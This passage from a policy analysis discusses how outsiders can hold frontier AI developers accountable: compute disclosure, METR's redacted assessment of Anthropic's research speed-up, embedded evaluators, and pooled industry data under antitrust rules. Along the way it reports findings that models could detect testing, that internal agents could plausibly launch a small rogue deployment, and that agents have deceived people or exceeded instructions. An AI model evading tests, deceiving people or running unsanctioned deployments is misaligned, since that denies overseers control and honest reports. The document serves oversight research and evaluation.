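| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 2.7 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 1.3 |

SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because most of its chips were in two well-studied data centres in Memphis. For OpenAI, Epoch AI could estimate the number of chips from the electrical capacity the company disclosed, then compare the estimate with press reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025. The estimate and the reported spending agree well. If OpenAI's chip count grew at a constant percentage rate from 386,000 to 1.74 million during the year, it averaged about 900,000, and renting that many for a year at $2 per chip per hour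 costs $15.8 billion.

The evidence on Anthropic was less direct. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, or 74% of OpenAI's, while reported cloud bills put Anthropic's spending at just over 40% of OpenAI's. Both figures could be right if Anthropic expanded late in the year.

Google's and Meta's compute is the hardest to estimate, even though both companies are listed, because their accounts cover chips that also run cloud services, advertising and recommendations. Google has disclosed that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, but that half includes some use of its Gemini models. The estimated intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that outsiders can't tell which had more compute.

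### Publishing totals every day

One proposal would have each large developer publish an audited total of its compute spending roughly every day, split between training and inference. The concern is that the first company to approach human-level AI would rush to use as much compute as possible to extend its lead, and would try to hide it. The published figures would let rivals and the public see the surge and raise the alarm. Executives who understated the figures would face criminal penalties.

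Quarterly accounts would be slow to show a surge in spending. If Anthropic had sharply increased its spending on 1 July 2026, the public would have learned of it 124 days later, and only as part of a three-month total. Daily figures would reduce the wait to a day or two.

Company accounts would not reveal an ordinary training run. Anthropic spent about $109 million a day on compute in the third quarter. A run costing $140 million over ninety days would add $1.6 million a day, or 1.4%. At fourfold annual growth, spending rises by that much in less than four days. A run ten times as large would probably be visible.

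The proposal's harder problem is that a developer can change what its chips do without changing what it spends. It pays for a long-term contract whether the chips serve customers or train a model, so if it moved half of them from customers to research, total spending would stay the same. Only the split between training and inference would change, and that is the easiest part to manipulate. In reinforcement learning, for example, the chips spend much of their time generating answers, which is technically inference. An auditor can't tell from invoices what the chips were doing, and would need the records of the software that assigns jobs to chips and a fixed rule that counts work by its purpose.

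Publishing figures frequently would also give more away. A sudden rise and fall in training compute could show rivals when a large run began and ended. Daily inference figures would reveal how many customers a new product had attracted or lost. Rivals who saw a surge might also speed up instead of raising the alarm, which would make the race worse.

Monthly totals published a month late would avoid much of this. A lasting shift of compute from customers to research would become public within about two months, while the exact dates of training runs would stay hidden. The developer could still give an auditor daily records.

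### Good evidence about companies, not about models

Company accounts are most useful for accountability when the question is about a company or the industry. Researchers can use them to see which companies have the resources to train the largest models and how fast those resources are growing. They can also use them to test explanations of progress. METR attributed 80% of a recent speed-up in Anthropic's research to AI itself, but *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the share is under half after accounting for growth in R&D compute. Such disputes are easier to settle when companies report R&D compute on its own line, as MiniMax and Z.ai did.

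Company accounts, like other company-wide totals, give a rival little help in replicating results. Denain and Wu point out that if most R&D spending goes on finding out what works, a rival that learns the answer can copy the result for a fraction of the cost. At OpenAI in 2024 that fraction would have been about a tenth. A rival can use the accounts to work out how much it could save, but not which experiments succeeded. The accounts may do more harm in negotiations, since every chip supplier now knows that Anthropic was short of compute in the summer of 2026. Anthropic also warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which both supply it and compete with it, could gain insight into its needs, though they can learn about those needs from their own contracts with Anthropic.

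A more serious weakness is that the rules depend on how a company raises money, not on how powerful its models are. OpenAI is still private, though Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that it is expected to list next year. Its audited accounts for 2025 became public only through a leak, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. They showed costs of $34 billion, nearly half of which went to Microsoft. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June 2026, but like Google and Meta it has large businesses besides AI. A law could close these gaps by requiring every large developer to report R&D and inference compute separately, including private companies and the AI divisions of larger companies.

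## METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

Company accounts show that Anthropic is spending more on compute, but it takes internal records to tell whether its models are improving faster because of that spending or because AI systems now do part of the research. In 2026 Anthropic opened many of its records to METR, a nonprofit evaluator, which published its conclusions on 5 November. METR had to leave out most of the evidence that had persuaded it, because Anthropic thought the evidence could help other developers.

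### What METR saw

METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's own list of the data, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), also includes measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used for each, and forecasts for a future model.

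Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. It relied on Anthropic's records and staff, so any error in the records could have carried over into its conclusions. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer before METR had reached a conclusion. The only public figure for that split is still Anthropic's own, and it covers one week in July.

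### What METR concluded

Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task is one with a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR said it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

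| Estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times |
| Index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

A 1.9-fold speedup would raise Anthropic's progress from about 15.5 points a year to about 29. But the 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumption about the benchmark tasks' relative difficulty. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative analyses fit the data about equally well, and at 1.1 times there would be hardly any acceleration to explain.

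METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. On the simplest reading, if the pace of progress has doubled, AI added 0.8 times the old rate and everything else added 0.2. If the pace is only 1.3 times the old one, an 80% share means AI added about a quarter of the old rate. METR called the 80% figure substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own researchers did not agree on a number. METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Tadepalli, who puts AI's share at under half, points to growth in all R&D compute, which includes experiments, so the two claims don't directly contradict each other.

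In informal polls, Anthropic staff said on average that the most capable internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for chips to run it, and the experiment may find nothing. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though some researchers described early signs of such contributions.

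### How the redaction rules worked

METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions. Before publication, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the text without METR's agreement. METR could then tell readers whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the removed information.

METR used that second right fully. It wrote that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative in reaching them. It added a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The comparison below pairs the withheld categories that Bot Mutiny lists from that table with what METR published on the same subjects.

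| Subject | What METR published | What Anthropic withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress | Index scores, including those of unreleased models | Key intermediate measures |
| Better methods | That faster growth in training compute was not the cause | Estimates of algorithmic progress |
| AI's contribution | A rough share of 80%, quotations from researchers, staff polls | Some of the evidence for and against other explanations |
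| What comes next | That METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration | Details of bottlenecks and forecasts |

METR could not always describe a redaction clearly, because a clear description would have revealed what was redacted. Even so, readers can sometimes learn from what remains. One Anthropic researcher's answer appears as "My favored interpretation: [redacted non-AI factor]". A reader can tell that at least one insider preferred an explanation other than AI, but can't judge whether that explanation is good.

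Anthropic's reason is stronger for some of this evidence than for the rest. A rival could use a list of bottlenecks to choose which problems to work on, and estimates of algorithmic progress for each stage of training to find the largest savings. A single company-wide estimate of algorithmic efficiency would reveal much less, especially if given as a range. Outsiders already publish such estimates for the whole industry, and Anthropic released its loss curve a month later.

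### What a reader can check

The trend in benchmark scores is the easiest part to check, because METR published it as a chart with a point for each model. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) used an AI model to redraw the chart with different trend lines.

The main question was whether progress had sped up permanently or had jumped once. Anthropic's Mythos models belong to a larger family than its Opus models, and a company can make a bigger model only occasionally. If the first Mythos model explained the whole rise, progress would return to its old pace. dprkay fitted a jump at that model followed by a new line, and the new line was still 1.63 times as steep as the old one. Starting the steeper line ten weeks later gave 1.69. Both figures are below METR's 1.9 but inside its interval. dprkay guessed that the pace had been about 1.5 times the old one for much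 of 2026 and had reached double only recently, though the pattern could be noise.

Nobody could have estimated this well without the scores of unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that someone could still argue from public models alone that Mythos was a single step and the underlying pace had not changed. Adding the internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 times, which Anthropic had published earlier, to 1.9. A few points on a chart were therefore very useful for holding Anthropic accountable.

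METR had replaced the names of the unreleased models with labels, but dprkay guessed what some of them were. "Model 2" and "Model 3 Early" had the same dates as models that Anthropic had released. dprkay inferred that each was a different version of the released model with the same date, built from the same pretrained model. Their scores differed from those of the released models by 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the current pace. "Model 4" was probably a Mythos model, because it scored so well and came when another one was due. Anthropic has not confirmed these guesses.

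The guesses, if correct, would help a rival very little, since they concern names and scores, not methods. But they do show that a label does little to hide a model's identity when it appears with exact dates and scores. METR could have made the models harder to match to public releases by rounding the dates to the nearest month. That would move a point by at most half a month, or 1.2 index points at the current pace, which is small compared with a year's rise of 29.

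METR's account of the private version also lets readers compare it with what Anthropic told the public. Anthropic said in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and conceded that the true factor might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but readers could easily have taken it to mean 1.3, and only someone who had read both versions could have noticed that the estimate was so close to two.

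The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the main assessment, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, read her colleagues' main assessment and concluded that Anthropic had crossed it. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected rather than what it had observed so far. The timing doesn't prove that METR caused the change, but the public could compare the two positions.

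A reader can't check the 80% share, the claim about bottlenecks or METR's view of what comes next. The headline figure depends less on the redacted evidence than one might expect. Benchmark scores alone gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis, and after seeing everything METR still would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might have interpreted it differently if they had seen it, so the redactions may also deprive the public of that disagreement.

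METR could have published each team member's own estimate of the pace and of AI's share without revealing any secrets. The team was not unanimous, and these estimates would have shown whether one person dissented slightly or the team was badly split.

### Requests for the full report

McCandlish, who is responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but preferred a redacted report to none. He took METR to be implying that it had a stronger case than it could show publicly. He also supported a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the redacted material.

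A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full report on 27 November. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not share the omitted information because it was highly commercially sensitive. She called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He accepted that Anthropic had a case for not publishing the material, but said it could still show the committee a copy in confidence, and asked for one by 11 December.

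Byrne has the better argument on the reason Anthropic gave. The risk that other developers would learn from the evidence justifies not publishing it, but applies to a confidential reader only if that reader might leak it. Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaks, since each additional reader could be the source of one. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, though it believes the attackers got no sensitive information. But White did not mention leaks in the letter. The committee could offer to have a few technical specialists from the government's AI Security Institute read the report on Anthropic's premises and advise the committee, which would involve fewer people and no copies.

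### Earlier reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. The first two reviews covered sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. The May and November 2026 reviews covered AI that automates research. An October 2026 review, which is not in the table below, covered misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings.

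| METR's review | Subject | Confidential evidence METR had | What METR concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal review, written and spoken answers | Risk low, redactions justified |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report and other materials | Risk very low, but several supporting claims weak |
| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models | Some internal tests, monitoring results and survey data | Risk very low, but the report did not establish it |
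| November 2026 | Automated research by the models of July 2026 | Private version of the report and extensive internal data | Risk low, but an early warning threshold plausibly crossed |

In the first review, Anthropic asked METR to judge the redactions as well as the report's argument. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) considered what kind of information Anthropic had removed and how much, whether the public reasons for removing it were sound, whether the redactions balanced the company's interests against society's interest in transparency, and whether any of them affected METR's disagreements with the report.

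Anthropic had redacted the status of some internal research and technical details of how it filtered data, trained models and changed them between generations. It marked each redaction where it occurred, so readers knew that the rest of the text was complete. METR agreed that the details would plausibly help competitors and that publishing them would add little to transparency or safety. It found only two redactions material to its assessment. One was an estimate of the increase in effective compute (the number of operations performed, adjusted for improvements in algorithms) from an earlier model to Opus 4. The other was a description of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR asked Anthropic to summarise both, and the final report described the kind of information removed and stated that METR had seen it.

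This is close to an ideal case for partial disclosure. Anthropic hid little and marked what it hid, and METR said which gaps mattered. METR's private comments also improved the report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, while the published version listed 3 and 9, in part because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. However, METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to a checklist of assumptions on which METR expected its conclusions to depend.

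By March 2026 METR was less satisfied. It thought the tests of Opus 4.6 might be unreliable because the model could tell when it was being tested. METR agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident, which anyone could check.

In May, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field of research.

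That report had no redactions for METR to comment on, but Anthropic had left out the underlying evidence, including test suites, internal monitoring and most of the survey data. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that METR did not examine whether leaving it out was appropriate. A report with no redactions can therefore disclose less than a heavily redacted one, so a count of redactions means little unless the evaluator also says what evidence the company left out.

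In November METR reported Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it, whereas a year earlier it had judged the reasons sound. The November redactions were also far more extensive, and METR wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgment much more than would be ideal.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced a longer-term arrangement on 15 October, while the assessment was still under way. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as compute and training information, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic would instead let evaluators see the information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. It compared the evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside banks.

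Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto publication of their conclusions, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require narrow redactions. The consulting firm Accenture and SecureBio, which works on biological risks, are also evaluators, with less access and more limited rights to publish.

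OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged on 12 September to give evaluators similar access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall well short of the pledge, because each evaluator has an agreed task and gets the access OpenAI thinks the task needs.

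| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Subject | Risk assessments | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice |
| Publication | No company veto | Two reports |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI may request them for confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
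| Timing | METR published its November assessment a week after its work ended | OpenAI can request delays |

OpenAI's right to request delays comes from its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and what it was unable to assess. But it can't publish something it learned only from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it. Suppose an engineer mentions that one stage of training rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes. Apollo could report this if it confirmed it in the training records. If it found nothing there and OpenAI declined to attest, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited Apollo's conclusions. At Anthropic, METR quoted eleven researchers in its assessment.

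METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can set its own priorities within that run and sample from the model's saved versions and records. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some findings along the way. None of these tasks would give the public a compute figure or an estimate of algorithmic efficiency, but they could show whether OpenAI trains its models as it says it does, which is harder to learn from such figures.

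### Whether the evaluators are independent

Under the independence standard in Anthropic's announcement, evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it for money or operations.

METR comes fairly close. It took no payment for the assessment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly for data analysis. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could afford to lose free access. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Disclosure doesn't remove the problem, because AI companies want to hire people with the skills to assess them, and the prospect of a job could influence an assessor who hasn't yet received an offer.

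Accenture fits the standard less well. Anthropic pays it directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Its revenue is around $70 billion a year, so it hardly depends on the fee, but it has built much of its work on Claude and so has reasons not to embarrass Anthropic. Anthropic says that the money should come from a government or a pooled fund, and that it is paying because neither kind of funding exists yet.

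Companies also pay their financial auditors, and investors find the audits useful. But financial auditors must follow legal standards for what they examine and report, and regulators can punish them. Stanciuc notes that no such standards exist for evaluators inside AI companies. Until they do, an evaluator's record is better evidence of its independence than the terms of its contract.

METR's record is good. It called Anthropic's argument inadequate in May, criticised the wording of the August risk report in November and told readers how much Anthropic had removed. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so it probably did not set out to prove one. That matters because the conclusion may have suited Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. Some investors would welcome the news that its models were improving twice as fast.

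Access is a harder problem than payment. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. An evaluator without access can't do this work, however well funded it is, and no law requires Anthropic to give METR access. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British government's AI Security Institute for testing. White's letter three months later still described work with the institute as an important collaboration, but Anthropic evidently decides when to collaborate.

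An evaluator can report each refusal, as METR did when Anthropic dropped the check on compute and as Apollo can when OpenAI declines to attest. Reporting a refusal makes it embarrassing but doesn't produce the missing answer. METR also has some protection because it has worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as well as Anthropic, so no single company can end its work.

A narrow scope is easier to defend in a first trial than in a permanent arrangement. An evaluator with one well-defined question may answer it more thoroughly than one that can investigate anything. Apollo's six people have four months, or about two person-years, whereas METR's assessment of Anthropic took about half a person-year. However, a company could choose questions that are unlikely to produce unwelcome answers. Letting the evaluator choose at least one question, and publish any questions the company rejects,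 would reduce this risk.

Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Nobody has yet repeated METR's assessment. Anthropic could give the same records to a second evaluator, which would write down its own estimates of the pace and of AI's share before discussing them with METR. If the two agreed, readers wouldn't have to rely on METR alone to believe the figures, and other developers would learn nothing more about Anthropic's methods.

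## METR's joint report on four companies

About six months before its assessment of Anthropic, METR published a report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each of which gave it confidential information. Most of the report's conclusions were about the industry as a whole. Pooling information this way lets a company contribute a fact without being named as the source, as long as nobody can work out which company it came from.

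### How METR produced the report

According to METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025), METR originally planned to assess each company as a whole, instead of one model at a time, and combine the results into a public assessment. It wanted to know whether the industry in aggregate posed a significant near-term risk of people losing control of AI.

The pilot ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their chain of thought, the text a model writes while it reasons. METR asked the companies what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress had been. It tested the models, wrote a private report for each company, and asked each one which non-public information it could publish. METR then wrote the public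 report, which came out on 19 May. The public report is over 300 pages long, according to METR's law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026).

| Stage | What a company could do | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Before approving any evidence | Leave without any public mention | Nothing |
| Approving evidence | Remove or anonymise non-public information about itself | METR would tell readers if it thought the removal highly relevant to its conclusions |
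| One week before publication | Read a draft and comment on it | METR did not need its approval |

The companies approved the evidence but "had no editorial control", in METR's words (reposted in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*). Some earlier arrangements required METR to submit its evaluations to a company for approval, and such terms persisted after the pilot. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic alone that October, and the company could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing. A company probably gives up its veto more readily when the text says little about it by name.

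The right to leave silently was a bigger concession to the companies. A company could read METR's private report and leave before approving any evidence, without the public ever learning that it had taken part. Companies with bad results have the most reason to leave, so a report on those that stay could make the industry look safer than it is. METR could reduce this problem by naming the companies it invites before the work begins, although some might then refuse to take part.

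METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. METR depends on good working relationships with the companies, and this affected its decisions. It contested redactions only when it had a strong reason, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

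### What the companies let METR publish

METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have made it robust against a serious effort to shut it down, though METR expected a robust deployment to become more plausible within months.

The companies also let METR publish some facts about how they designed and trained their models. According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), none of the companies' most capable models could reason at length without writing the reasoning down. The companies stated that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. These facts help outsiders judge how far they can trust a model's written reasoning. A rival learns that the leading companies had not yet moved to a design that reasons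 at length without text, but this would help it little in building a better model.

A statement about all four companies hides nothing about any one of them, because it applies to each. If someone later showed that Meta had trained its models' reasoning to look legible, Meta could not say that the statement was only about the industry. If a statement were true of only three of the four, readers would not know which company was the exception, but that company would know that the statement was true of its three rivals.

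METR also charted incidents in which agents had deceived people or exceeded their instructions. It combined incidents that companies had reported to it privately with others from public documents and its own tests, which gave readers more cases than they could have collected themselves.

METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, though they had removed some interesting supporting details. In its November assessment, by contrast, METR had to omit most of the evidence it found most informative about Anthropic. Pooling may have helped, because a company that can anonymise a fact has less need to remove it. But the November assessment was about the pace of research, and the best evidence on that includes figures that would be more valuable to rivals.

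### Working out a rival's share of a total

Developers could also pool their numbers. Suppose three developers tell an intermediary how much training compute they each used in a year, and the intermediary publishes only the total, 9×10^26 FLOP. The public learns that none of them used more than that. A developer that used 2×10^26 can subtract its own figure and learn that the other two used 7×10^26 between them, but either of those two might have used almost none of that or almost all of it.

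If only two companies contribute to a total, each can subtract its own figure from it and get the other's exactly. The public still can't work out the individual figures, but the two rivals can, and they are the ones a scheme meant to protect commercial secrets most needs to keep them from.

Three contributors have reasonable protection only if their rivals know little else. If the developer that used 2×10^26 has good evidence that one of the others used between 2.5×10^26 and 3.5×10^26, it can infer that the remaining one used between 3.5×10^26 and 4.5×10^26. Any two of the three could also share their figures and calculate the third exactly.

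A total also does little to protect a contributor much larger than the rest. Suppose the three developers used 7.5×10^26, 1×10^26 and 0.5×10^26 FLOP. The second can subtract its own figure from the total and learn that the largest used at most 8×10^26, which is only 7% above the true figure. Even an outsider who knows which developer is the largest can use the total as a rough estimate of its compute.

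Repeated totals reveal more when the membership changes. Suppose a fourth developer joins the original three, and the intermediary adds the newcomer's figure to the old total and publishes the result. If the total rises from 9×10^26 to 12×10^26, anyone can see that the newcomer used 3×10^26. If two developers join at the same time, the public learns only their combined figure, but each of them can work out the other's. At least three would have to join at once to prevent this.

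A departure reveals less if the totals cover different periods, because the remaining members' figures will have changed as well. Suppose four developers used 12×10^26 FLOP in one half-year, one left, and the other three used 12.6×10^26 in the next. An analyst who thinks the three increased their compute 1.8- to 2.4-fold can calculate that they used between 5.25×10^26 and 7×10^26 in the first half-year. The developer that left must therefore have used between 5×10^26 and 6.75×10^26, a much narrower range than the tenfold ones in section two.

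Subtotals cause the same problem. If METR's four companies published their total compute and a subtotal for Google and Meta, anyone could subtract to get the combined figure for Anthropic and OpenAI. Each of those two could then subtract its own figure to get the other's.

Rounding helps a little. If the intermediary rounds each total to the nearest 10^26, a figure calculated from two totals can be off by up to 10^26 in either direction. The intermediary could also keep the list of members secret, but then nobody could tell whether a fall in the total meant the industry had slowed or a member had left.

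None of these precautions helps if someone breaks into the intermediary, which holds every contributor's exact figures. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. In May 2026, the month of the joint report, attackers tried to reach METR's internal data through part of its systems that it had accidentally exposed. They failed, but METR (2026) considered it a near miss and increased its spending on security.

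### The antitrust safety zone

American antitrust officials have long had to decide when competitors can safely pool figures. They worry mainly about collusion. Hospitals that can see one another's prices might keep them high without explicitly agreeing to. In health-care guidance from 1993, revised in 1996, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) described a "safety zone" of exchanges that they would not challenge except in extraordinary circumstances.

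*Statement of Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission Enforcement Policy* set conditions for surveys of prices and pay. A third party, such as a university or trade association, had to manage the survey, and the data had to be more than three months old. Each published statistic needed at least five contributors, none of them accounting for more than 25% of it. It also had to be impossible for recipients to identify any contributor's figures.

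The 25% cap limits what a member can learn by subtracting its own figure from the total. The remainder is at least 75% of the total, and no rival accounts for more than 25%, so the member's upper limit for any one rival is at least three times that rival's true figure. In the three-developer example, if the other two used 3×10^26 and 4×10^26, the upper limit of 7×10^26 is only 1.75 times the larger figure.

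Companies in many other industries also relied on the guidance for about three decades, according to Davis Polk's *DOJ withdraws three outdated healthcare antitrust policies* (2023). The Justice Department withdrew it on 3 February 2023, calling it overly permissive on subjects such as information sharing. The FTC followed with a 3–0 vote. Hogan Lovells' *FTC joins DOJ in rescinding health care antitrust policies* (2023) dates the vote to 14 July and criticizes the FTC for not explaining what was outdated.

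The Justice Department had given fuller reasons in a speech announcing the withdrawal, *Principal Deputy Assistant Attorney General Doha Mekki of the Antitrust Division* (Mekki, 2023), which criticised several of the conditions. Mekki argued that an exchange through an intermediary can do as much harm as a direct one, and sometimes more, and that machine learning and pricing algorithms can make old data valuable. Mekki also argued that having five contributors does not guarantee safety, especially if together they hold much of the market.

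Mekki also cited a case in which 14 oil and petrochemical companies exchanged data on employees' pay. The data looked somewhat aggregated, but the court found that the companies could effectively disaggregate it, so having 14 contributors was not enough to protect it.

In a more recent case, the Justice Department accused an intermediary, Agri Stats, of unlawfully sharing information on price, output and costs among competing meat processors. Farm Policy News' *DOJ Reaches Settlement with Agri Stats Over Meat Price-Fixing* (2026) reports that a settlement proposed in May 2026 would bar the company from revealing contributors' identities, ranking companies or disclosing figures for individual plants except under narrow conditions. METR avoids comparing companies, which has a similar effect, although ranking them by safety would be far more useful to the public than ranking meat processors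 by price.

The agencies may still write new rules. They opened an inquiry on 23 February 2026 into guidance on collaboration between competitors, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026), and the FTC listed data sharing among the possible subjects. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, asks them in its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) to restore the old zone as a starting point and to add wider protection for data that is aggregated, anonymised or old enough.

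### Too few frontier developers

Meeting the old conditions would no longer protect AI developers from an antitrust case, but the conditions are still a useful test of whether a pool hides its members' figures. Developers could easily meet some of them, since a nonprofit could collect the figures and researchers could study trends with three-month-old data. METR's evidence was nine to thirteen weeks old when it published the joint report, so most of it would have been slightly too recent.

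The requirements on the number and size of contributors are harder to meet. METR's report covers four companies, and the minimum is five. Epoch AI's estimates in section five of the compute developers were using at the end of 2025 imply the following shares.

| Developer | Share of a five-company pool | Share of METR's four |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 28% | 32% |
| Google DeepMind | 26% | 29% |
| Anthropic | 19% | 22% |
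| Meta | 16% | 18% |
| SpaceXAI | 10% | Not a member |

Adding SpaceXAI brings the pool up to five, but the central estimates put both OpenAI and Google over the cap. The estimates are uncertain enough that all five companies could be just under it. On the central estimates, bringing OpenAI's share down to 25% would take new members with the equivalent of another 830,000 H100 chips between them, which is more than SpaceXAI has. Recruiting a few small developers would satisfy the rule on the number of members but hardly change the shares.

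The cap would be even harder to meet for individual training runs, which vary more in size. If one member's run uses k times as much compute as each of the others', the pool needs at least 3k + 1 members to keep that member's share at or below 25%. At the 4.4-fold yearly growth used in section two, a developer half a year ahead of its rivals would use about twice their compute, so the pool would need at least seven members. There may not be that many developers near the frontier willing to join.

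Five companies could meet the cap by publishing their average growth rate instead of their total compute. Each company would then have a weight of 20%. Researchers would not learn how much compute the industry used, but they could still see whether compute growth was speeding up.

Some of Mekki's objections would remain. The five companies hold much of the frontier market, and they are better equipped than most businesses to infer individual figures from a total. McDermott's *DOJ clarifies stance on information-sharing practices with SOI* advises businesses to consider whether others could trace even anonymous, aggregated data to a particular competitor. Companies could use figures about plans to coordinate, which would make those figures riskier than figures about the past, so a pool should cover only completed training runs.

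### What an industry finding leaves out

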